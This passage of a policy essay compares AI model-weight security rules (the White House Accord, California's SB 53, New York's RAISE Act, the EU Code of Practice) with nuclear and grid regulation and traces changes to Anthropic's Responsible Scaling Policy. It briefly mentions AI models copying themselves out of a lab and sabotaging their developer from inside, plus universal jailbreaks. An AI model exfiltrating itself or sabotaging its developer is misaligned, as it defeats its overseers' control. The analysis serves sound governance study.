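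These exercises can have conflicts of interest too. In 2004 the nuclear industry hired Wackenhut to provide the mock attackers, but the company also supplied the guards at nearly half of the plants, so its attackers had a commercial reason not to embarrass their colleagues. An AI lab that picks its own testers creates a similar problem.

#### The CIP standards

The grid rules group computer systems into high, medium and low impact according to how much damage an attack could do, and require stronger protection for the higher groups. A control system is at least medium impact if its failure could quickly remove 1,500 megawatts of generation at one plant.

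Many requirements are specific. For important systems, operators have to check for new security updates at least every 35 days and remove a departing employee's access within 24 hours. An auditor can compare a list of departures with the access logs to see whether the company complied. This makes the rules easy to enforce, but a company can meet both deadlines and still have a network a skilled attacker could break into.

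In 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations and withheld its name from the public version of the notice. In 2020, FERC and NERC staff stopped releasing even these edited notices because the details could help attackers. FERC staff still publish general lessons from audits. The public can read every grid requirement but does not learn which utilities have broken them. Legislators who copied this model for AI would get inspections but very little public accountability, unless they also required a safe form of reporting, such as publishing each lab's overall result once it had fixed the faults.

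#### Where the comparison with AI fails

A separate NRC rule excuses nuclear operators from designing their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government; that defence is the state's job. Labs at SL4 or SL5 would have to withstand covert operations by foreign states. The nuclear rules therefore provide a model for inspection, but no precedent for making a private company meet that goal alone.

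Model weights also differ from the assets that nuclear and electricity standards protect. Nuclear fuel is heavy, and a missing piece shows up in an inventory. A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, so counting the files doesn't reveal the theft. The CIP standards mainly aim to keep electricity flowing, and operators can restore power after an attack, but a lab can't retrieve a stolen copy of its weights.

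Most power companies can recover approved security costs from customers who have little choice of supplier. AI labs compete with each other and with foreign companies, and they rebuild their systems far more often than a utility replaces a power station. Regulators also know less about what they are trying to prevent at AI labs. Mitch and colleagues point out that there is little precedent for a private AI company's security failure causing serious harm to society.

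AI should be easier to inspect in one respect, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. A small agency could inspect them all if it could recruit people who understand both espionage and training clusters.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen voluntary outside checks. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

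Trump called the pact "morally binding". The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the pact as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

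The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the following dates with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
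| Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

None of the five commitments mentions model weights or names an attacker that a lab must withstand. "Technical safety controls" could include protection against theft, but a company could also interpret the phrase as filters and tests of model behaviour. Companies have agreed to announce only the roadmap. They don't have to publish their minimum standards or the auditors' findings, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline while remaining below SL3, and the public might not find out.

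The auditors also need rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both come from people in the auditing business, who would gain from a requirement for accredited auditors. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for one that asks fewer questions. The government could reduce this risk by approving the auditors, assigning them to labs and setting a minimum level of access.

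Britain hasn't settled the question either. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but isn't seeking to mandate them. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British regulation, including the lack of independent verification, legal powers to access models and a power to stop dangerous activity.

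### Costs and risks of compulsion

A common rule keeps careful labs from being put at a disadvantage by less careful rivals, but strict isolation still slows everyone's research. IAPS recommends a small government pilot of secure inference, which means running finished models under advanced protection, to find out whether it is feasible and what it costs. Legislators should want those results before they require such protection for every customer-facing server.

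Binding rules can become outdated or reward paperwork over security. The power grid's first supply-chain security standard took effect more than four years after FERC ordered it in 2016. At that speed, a rule written for one generation of AI could take effect several generations later. Auditors may also prefer controls that leave a neat record, and a company told to isolate a network may build a weaker substitute and call it equivalent. Regular attack tests help with both problems because they measure whether defenses work, whatever technology the lab uses. Legislators could let the agency update technical details while still deciding who must comply and how severe the penalties are.

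**Foreign staff.** Requiring a US security clearance for all research would exclude many of the people who do it. The rules for nuclear plants are a less drastic precedent because they allow foreign nationals unescorted access after background checks. Labs could vet everyone according to their access and reserve the strictest checks for people who can copy weights or change the controls. Some capable people would still lose access because the government couldn't verify their history, and they could leave for a competitor abroad.

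**Inspection could bring labs and the state closer together.** Examiners with full access could learn trade secrets, and an agency could threaten suspension to win unrelated concessions from a lab. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would keep examiners out of content moderation and business decisions, but a purpose as broad as "national security" could cover a great deal. Separating inspectors from agencies that buy AI and letting labs appeal to a court would be safer. Publishing the criteria would also help, because outsiders can't tell whether officials apply secret criteria fairly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration hadn't publicly released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

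Security has high fixed costs, which gives large firms an advantage. A programme costing $100 million a year would take 1 percent of a $10 billion research budget but 20 percent of a $500 million one. Mitch and colleagues recommend requirements in proportion to risk, which would spare small firms with ordinary models. A small firm with a very dangerous model is harder to accommodate. The government could offer such firms space in a shared secure data centre, though that would put several valuable models in one place.

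### Whether strict security is premature

Someone who accepts the need for rules might still think SL4 or SL5 isn't justified yet. In May 2026 IAPS estimated that China's AI ecosystem was about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Most of the leading Chinese models known to outsiders are open-weight, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, so anyone can download them. On this view, a thief gains a few months' advantage at most, while strict security slows the leading labs every day.

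The disagreement depends on how much strict security slows a lab, how much it reduces the chance of theft, and how much time a theft would save a rival. As a rough example, suppose strict security slows a lab by 10 percent, so it loses 1.2 months of progress a year, and a theft would save a rival eight months. If the lab cares only about its lead, strict security is worthwhile when it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 8). If the rival is only four months behind, a theft would save it at most four months, and the reduction has to be more than 30 points.

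This calculation leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists could do with a stolen model before an equally capable one became freely available. It also assumes that the gap stays the same. If AI doubled one lab's pace of research and its rival's pace didn't change, the lab's lead would grow by a year of ordinary progress every year, and its weights would become much more valuable to steal. Rivals may also be close behind partly because they have already copied models' outputs or stolen research, in which case the small gap is a sign of weak security.

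The objection is stronger against strict day-to-day restrictions than against preparation. A law could require labs to have suitable buildings and chips ready by 2029, but apply the most disruptive rules only to models that cross a dangerous capability threshold and have no open-weight equivalent. Labs would have to pay for some protection they might never use. But if they didn't start building until a model crossed the threshold, they could spend years with a model they knew they couldn't protect.

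## What must be published today and what may be withheld

California now requires large AI developers to publish safety and security protocols, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies that follow the official Code of Practice send full documents to a regulator and publish only summaries. All three systems let companies withhold security details, but they differ in who can see the withheld text.

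### California's vetoed bill

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have regulated how labs behave as well as what they publish. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modifications of them.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed "reasonable" cybersecurity suited to the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". The bill defined these as skilled, well-resourced adversaries who combine methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception, which resembles RAND's OC4. The bill didn't name a security level, so courts would have had to decide what was reasonable. Developers also couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

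The protocol would have had to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it. Developers would have published a copy, removing only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. They would not have had to explain these redactions to the public, but the state's Attorney General could have asked for the full text. From 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

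A developer would have had 72 hours to report stolen weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The state could have sought penalties for violations that led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a training run like Grok 4's, which cost an estimated $490 million, those limits would have been about $49 million and $147 million.

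SB 53, the law California passed a year later, kept the duty to publish and dropped most of the rest. Its early versions were stricter. One, described in a July 2025 California State Assembly analysis, included yearly outside audits from 2030, which the final law doesn't contain. A later analysis for the California Legislature lists other changes, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

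### The three current systems

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) amended New York's RAISE Act, which now uses much of the same wording.

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describes one way to meet those duties. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* explains that the Code is not binding. A company that doesn't sign it must satisfy the Act in some other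 way.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign the Code and provide models with systemic risk |
| **What they must write about weights** | How they "approach" securing unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders | "In detail", how they "handle" the same subject | Which attackers their security should stop, and how it does so |
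| **What the public gets** | The protocol, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model | The same | Summaries of the protocol and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| **What only officials get** | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus details of the company's owners and contacts | The full protocol and model reports |
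| **Grounds for removing text** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information |
| **Explaining removals to the public** | Required, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The same | Not required |
| **Keeping the full text** | Five years | Five years | The regulator receives a copy |
| **Reporting stolen weights** | Within 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured | Within 72 hours, on the same condition | Within five days, without that condition |
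| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None under the Code; under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Start date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

#### Describing the security of weights

Weight security is one of ten subjects that a Californian protocol has to cover, and a few general sentences on it might satisfy the requirement. New York's phrase "in detail" gives its regulator a better argument against a vague protocol, although the company can still redact the details afterwards.

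Neither state defines "unreleased" weights. The term could cover only the weights of models that haven't been launched, or any weights the company hasn't made available for download. The second reading makes more sense, because the weights of a model like Claude stay secret after launch and are still worth stealing. The EU Code avoids this ambiguity by requiring protection until the company publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them.

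The Code is also much more specific about attackers. Each company must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and "non-state external threats". Samwald and colleagues define the latter as operations comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major attack infrastructure. This definition almost exactly matches the criminal syndicate in RAND's OC3. The Code therefore sets a minimum, though it doesn't use RAND's levels.

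Its definition of insiders is also broad, including senior managers, planted employees and AI models that copy themselves out of the lab. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard seems narrower because it excludes sophisticated insiders.

An appendix lists the measures a company should use to reach its goal. The company should keep a register of every place where model weights are stored, encrypt the weights, review who has access at least every six months, and run background checks on people who could gain access. It should also limit the output of programs that can access the weights, and check training data for signs of tampering. Companies can use other measures that achieve the same purpose, and introduce them in stages as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

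#### Who can check a redaction

In California and New York, a lab that removes text from its protocol has to describe what kind of information is missing and why. Readers can ask about a gap, but they can't check whether the stated reason is genuine. California's SB 53 requires the lab to keep the missing text for five years but doesn't expressly give any official the right to see it. If the Attorney General suspected an improper redaction, they would have to rely on general powers of investigation. SB 1047 would have made such a redaction easier to investigate.

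New York could require more disclosure without passing a new law. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it make rules that require additional reporting or publication. The Act mentions sending protocols to the office but does not specify whether those would be complete copies.

A company that follows the Code gives the EU's AI Office its unredacted protocol within five business days of approving it, without being asked. By the time it releases a model, it must also provide a report that lists all its security measures and explains how they meet the Security Goal. The report should cover how far the measures match relevant guidance, and the Code gives RAND's study of weight security as an example. Only national security laws justify redactions in this report. A company acting in good faith can send the report up to 15 business days late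 if it provides an interim version first.

The public gets less from the Code. A company has to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so it can argue that a summary isn't needed. It can also remove sensitive information from the summaries without marking the gaps. An American reader may therefore learn that text has been removed when a European reader doesn't, although the European regulator can read the removed text.

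#### Reporting a theft

Suppose a lab discovers on 1 March that a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model, and nobody has yet been hurt. Under the Code, the lab would have to report this to the AI Office by 6 March, because the Code counts any unauthorised transfer of weights from secure storage as exfiltration. It would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

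Neither American law would require a lab to report that theft unless it led to death or injury. New York's shorter deadline doesn't change this, because the 72 hours start only when the lab has reason to believe that an incident meeting the definition has occurred.

None of the three systems requires the lab to tell the public about incidents. California will publish anonymous incident totals from January 2027, and New York will do the same from January 2028.

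#### Fines and honest mistakes

For a lab with yearly revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.01 percent of revenue, while the AI Act's is $300 million, or 3 percent. Such a lab is unlikely to buy an expensive security system just to avoid the Californian fine. The fine may still matter because customers could leave after a public finding that the lab broke the law, and because a lab can commit more than one violation.

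Both states can also fine a large developer that fails to follow its own protocol, which partly solves a problem with laws that only ban lying. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for breaking the protocol. If a lab promised that two people would approve every copy of its weights and didn't know that the system had failed, the state could still seek a penalty.

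### Federal attempts to override the states

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Both states' laws were therefore already modest when federal politicians tried to override them.

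In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, has contested every federal move of this kind since then. Even if EPIC is right that presidents and agencies cannot override state laws, Congress can do so by passing its own (pre-emption). SB 53 acknowledges this in its text.

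The most developed attempt so far is the Great American AI Act, a House draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the pre-emption applies to laws about AI development, which probably include both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035.

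In return, the federal government would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. According to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

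This exchange could improve security, because an auditor with enough access could find out whether a lab's controls work, which neither state requires anyone to check. But if the audits were confidential and the state laws lapsed, the public could lose its legal right to read the protocols. A federal law could avoid that by requiring both audits and published protocols.

Congress had not overridden either state's law by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard. California's law may also change, because the state's Department of Technology has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update its definitions of frontier models and developers.

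### Anthropic's voluntary rules

Labs can promise more openness than the law requires. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for redacting the Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum, discloses that each one exists, and tries to give a brief reason.

Anthropic's policy lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among the reasons for redacting a report. Unlike California's list, this one is open-ended, so Anthropic could add another reason without breaking the policy. But at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and they can object if they think the public version is misleading.

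Anthropic also promises an outside review when a report meets two conditions:

- **It covers a "highly capable" model.** This means a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.
- **It is "significantly redacted".** This means that the public version leaves out so much important information that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with Anthropic's conclusions about risk.

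Reviewers receive a copy with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They assess whether the redactions were justified and whether any hid information underlying a serious disagreement. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers cannot reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise criticise the company freely. Unlike SB 53, this process gives the public an independent opinion on text it can't read.

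The first condition became important in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met the AI research threshold. Anthropic didn't base that finding on what current models had done, so it is unclear which of them, if any, count as "highly capable". The most natural reading is that the next Risk Report should treat the condition as met, because expected acceleration is enough to cross the threshold under the policy. That report is due by February 2027 under the policy's schedule.

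The second condition depends partly on Anthropic's judgement. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that helps oversee the company) decides that it does. Under the April 2026 revision of the policy, the trust can also request a review when the two conditions aren't met, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

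The August report shows why this judgement is difficult, because readers can't tell how serious its six redacted caveats about security controls are. That is a good reason to have an outsider review the report even when Anthropic thinks the redactions are minor.

These promises may not be enforceable under SB 53. The law requires a developer to follow its published "frontier AI framework", but Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and uses separate documents to comply with California's rules. Skipping an outside review could therefore violate the policy but not the framework. Anthropic would still have to avoid misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

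### One paragraph under each system

The following paragraph is invented. It combines general promises with details that would help an attacker.

> **Invented paragraph: security of unreleased weights**
>
> (1) We aim to stop criminal groups and individual employees, but not foreign intelligence services. (2) Copying weights requires a second person's approval, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. (3) An alarm goes off if an account sends more than 50 gigabytes in a day. (4) Our monitoring doesn't yet cover the cluster in Building C, but will by June. (5) In March, an outside company found that our protection met SL2 but not SL3.

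The table gives the most plausible reading of each set of rules, although a regulator could interpret the vaguer duties differently.

| Sentence | California | New York | EU public summary | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers | Can leave out | Can probably leave out | Can probably leave out | Must provide |
| 2. Main controls | Must publish something similar, perhaps less specific | Must publish, probably with more detail | Must describe in general terms, if a summary is necessary | Must provide |
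| 3. Alarm setting | Can remove | Can remove | Can remove | Must describe the alarm, but perhaps not the exact setting |
| 4. Monitoring gap | Can remove | Can remove | Can remove | Must provide if it affects whether the lab meets its Security Goal |
| 5. Outside rating | Can leave out | Can leave out | Can leave out | Must provide any available review, within the limits of confidentiality agreements |

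A Californian lab could publish this version:

> We restrict who can copy unreleased weights and how much data can leave our systems. [Removed: alarm settings and details of monitoring. Reason: cybersecurity.]

The lab could reasonably remove the third and fourth sentences, since both would help a thief more than they would help the public. It still couldn't claim that it monitors every cluster, because that would be a materially false statement about its security.

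The first and fifth sentences are more useful to the public and less useful to an attacker, yet the lab can leave them out without explanation. A company must explain a redaction only when it removes information from a document, so a lab that never included its rating in the protocol has nothing to explain. A lab could therefore write a short, general protocol with no redactions, which might look more open than a detailed one with several marked gaps.

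New York requires detail, so a regulator could ask why a protocol describes two-person approval but leaves out whether the rule covers cloud providers' staff. SB 1047 would probably have been the strictest, because it would have required protocols that let an outsider tell whether the lab had followed them.

### What the rules leave out

Neither state requires a minimum level of security, so a lab can comply with a weak plan if it describes the plan honestly and follows it. The EU Code does set a minimum, but only for companies that sign it. That minimum doesn't mention foreign governments, but it requires companies to consider "other expected threat actors", which should include them if the model is valuable enough. The company makes that judgement first, and the AI Office can then question it.

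None of the three systems requires a lab to publish the level of security it has reached or the results of attack tests. Both states ask large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess their safeguards, but the description can leave out the results. The Code calls for outside security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and any available reports go to the AI Office.

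Research secrets receive much less protection than weights. The security item in the state laws covers only weights, and most of the Code's specific measures do too. If a lab had followed its own protocol, it could comply with either state law even while an employee copied the design of its next model.

A lab at or just below SL3, where the December 2026 reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic, can comply with SB 53 without publishing its rating. Under the EU Code, it would have to explain to the AI Office how its measures would stop a well-funded criminal group.

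## What published protocols have changed and what outsiders could check

Supporters of mandatory publication expect labs to behave better once outsiders can read their promises. Anthropic has the longest record for testing this, because it has published a protocol since September 2023 and lists its changes at the back of each new version. Readers have caught the company weakening its security promises, once within days. Anthropic answered its critics but didn't restore what it had removed.

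### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to early 2025

In the first version, Anthropic committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards and security kept the risk acceptable. It sorted these protections into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 applied to its models at the time, and ASL-3 would apply to more dangerous ones. Anthropic said it would pause if its models improved faster than its protections.

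Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company replaced a detailed list of ASL-3 measures with a general standard and criteria for meeting it, so that it could adapt as its understanding improved. It dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation because it didn't consider those models dangerous enough. It also clarified which attackers the ASL-3 measures should stop.

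After Anthropic rewrote its policy, readers could compare its list of attackers with RAND's scale. But the rewrite also made compliance harder to check. An employee can easily see whether a specific control exists, while deciding whether the company is "highly protected" takes judgement, and Anthropic makes that judgement about itself.

Anthropic also gave itself more room to lower its standards. Its 2023 policy let it loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

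Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March 2025. It required ASL-3 security to protect weights against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. A footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, the policy required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic hadn't defined that level in detail but intended it to stop theft by states.

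### The change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic rewrote the footnote. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

| Type of insider | March 2025 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Has such access, or can request it | Covered, except in highly sophisticated state operations | Not covered |
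| Works secretly for a state | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Not covered |

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. It thought the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting past the safeguards for almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. The other danger at this level came from models able to do a junior researcher's work. Anthropic's main worry there was that a model might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

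Critics noticed the change within days. They couldn't assess the claim about employees, because Anthropic hadn't published how many could request access. They also pointed out that criminals often break in through an employee's account, so a lab that can't stop a trusted employee may not stop a crime syndicate either. The objection is serious, but a hacker with a stolen login lacks the employee's knowledge and can't walk into the building. Critics further noted that ASL-3 security had to be enough until a model reached the next threshold, and by then a stolen copy might greatly speed up a rival's research.

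The timing led some to suspect that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic met the old standard with temporary measures that cost too much to keep. Readers can't tell which is right from the published versions, which record what Anthropic promised on each date but not what its systems could withstand.

### The dispute over cloud staff

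In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking even the narrower promise. His argument had four steps:

1. Anthropic promised to protect its weights against corporate espionage teams.
2. It serves its models from data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those buildings contain copies of the weights.
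3. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved, its own espionage team could get physical access to the machines and alter the records of who had been there.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka didn't think Anthropic was being very reckless, and put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt this within a year at about 6 percent. But he questioned whether the policy meant anything, because he thought a promise to stop corporate spies should cover the ones with the best opportunity.

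Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied without exception wherever the company ran its models, including in the cloud. He couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, instead said Habryka's scenario was outside the policy because the May update excluded sophisticated insiders. He thought "insider" naturally included people at other companies who had authorised access.

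Habryka had taken "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky's understanding also turned out to differ from the policy's text. He took a "sophisticated insider" to be someone with authorised access to the weights, but the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights". Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why Anthropic had chosen that wording.

| Who the exclusion covers | Does ASL-3 have to stop cloud staff? | What decides whether Anthropic kept its promise |
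|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff (Habryka) | Yes | Whether cloud staff can extract the weights |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky) | Yes, if they lack that authorisation | Whether unauthorised staff can extract the weights |
| Anyone with access to the systems (the literal wording) | Mostly no | Much less, because the promise leaves out many of the people who could try |

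Habryka estimated that a broad definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access.

Under the first two readings, the answer depends on how the servers are designed. Cloud companies design some servers to keep their own staff out, and someone standing next to a server can't necessarily read its data. But Anthropic was still developing the sealed hardware that would make extraction much harder. Karnofsky guessed that unauthorised staff would find extraction quite difficult, but he wasn't confident. An inspector would need access to both companies' systems to check.

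Because the text was public, an outsider could discover that a central term was unclear six months after Anthropic had adopted it. Karnofsky said he would argue for clarifying or revising it in the next version.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. At that threshold, it recommends that the whole industry take precautions against "opportunistic theft", which sounds less demanding than stopping corporate spies.

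The promise about states changed more. Anthropic had required itself to have security at roughly RAND's SL4 for models that dramatically speed up AI research, but it now only recommends this to the industry. It also removed language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have contained the risk of catastrophe and it hasn't yet done the same.

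Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the federal government had done little about AI safety. Third, Anthropic thought one company might be unable to meet the higher security levels alone.

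The evidence for the third reason is weaker than it looks. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 wasn't currently possible, but the promise it withdrew was closer to SL4. RAND's experts disagreed about SL4, and reaching it would be expensive, so Anthropic may still be right that it couldn't reach SL4 alone.

Williams and Freund also report the justification that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. If admitting a danger would force a company to pause, it has an incentive to interpret its test results generously.

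Nine months after version 3.0, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Crossing the threshold in its 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to protect its weights against states or stop, but the same progress might have fallen short of that threshold because Anthropic has since changed the measure. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that normal progress was equivalent to a 35-fold increase in computing power each year, so a doubled pace meant roughly a thousandfold increase. The equivalent figures in its current policy are ninefold and 81-fold.

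### Did publication improve Anthropic's conduct?

Anthropic says its published safety policy pushed it to build the ASL-3 safeguards, and Karnofsky said the policy focused the company on a few security measures, especially limits on outgoing data. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months and that lawmakers drew on the idea. A private policy might have motivated Anthropic's staff just as well, but competitors and lawmakers couldn't have copied it.

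Publishing protocols also let outsiders see when labs weakened them. Anthropic published the date, wording and reasons for its May 2025 change, so critics could compare the new wording with the old and dispute the reasons. A company with no published protocol could have made the same change without outsiders noticing.

On the less favourable reading, this exposure had little effect on security. Critics could embarrass Anthropic, but they couldn't make it protect its weights against trusted employees, and its August 2026 Risk Report still excluded such employees. Criticism may even have led the company to promise less. During the dispute with Habryka, Karnofsky wrote that he was coming to think the policy's level of detail was unlikely to be a good idea, because nobody could know so far in advance which measures would reduce risk most. Version 3.0 contains less of that detail, though the criticism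 may not have caused the change, since the costs of stronger security gave Anthropic a separate reason to make it.

An unrealistic promise can mislead people until it is withdrawn. Habryka had long considered protection against states unachievable, but he said Anthropic employees told him they were aiming for it and would pause if they failed. He also met people who based their views on AI strategy on the assumption that China couldn't steal the leading labs' weights. The less ambitious version 3.0 gave them better information. Williams and Freund similarly prefer openness about real constraints to promises the company won't keep, but they worry that other labs will lower their promises without publishing more in return.

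This is fairly good evidence that publishing a protocol makes a lab explain its actions, but weak evidence that it makes its model weights harder to steal.

### What METR saw and the public didn't

In 2026 Anthropic also let METR examine material it withheld from the public. METR's tasks included reviewing the February Risk Report's section on AI automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that this section didn't adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a staff survey that METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

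A careful reader of the public report might have noticed that gap, but assessing the survey required access to material outside the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the extra material METR received, including the survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring and five passages that Anthropic had redacted.

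The August report shows more clearly what access can reveal. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than double, which was the threshold for its strongest security recommendation. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

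The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but hid how close the result was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### The November assessment

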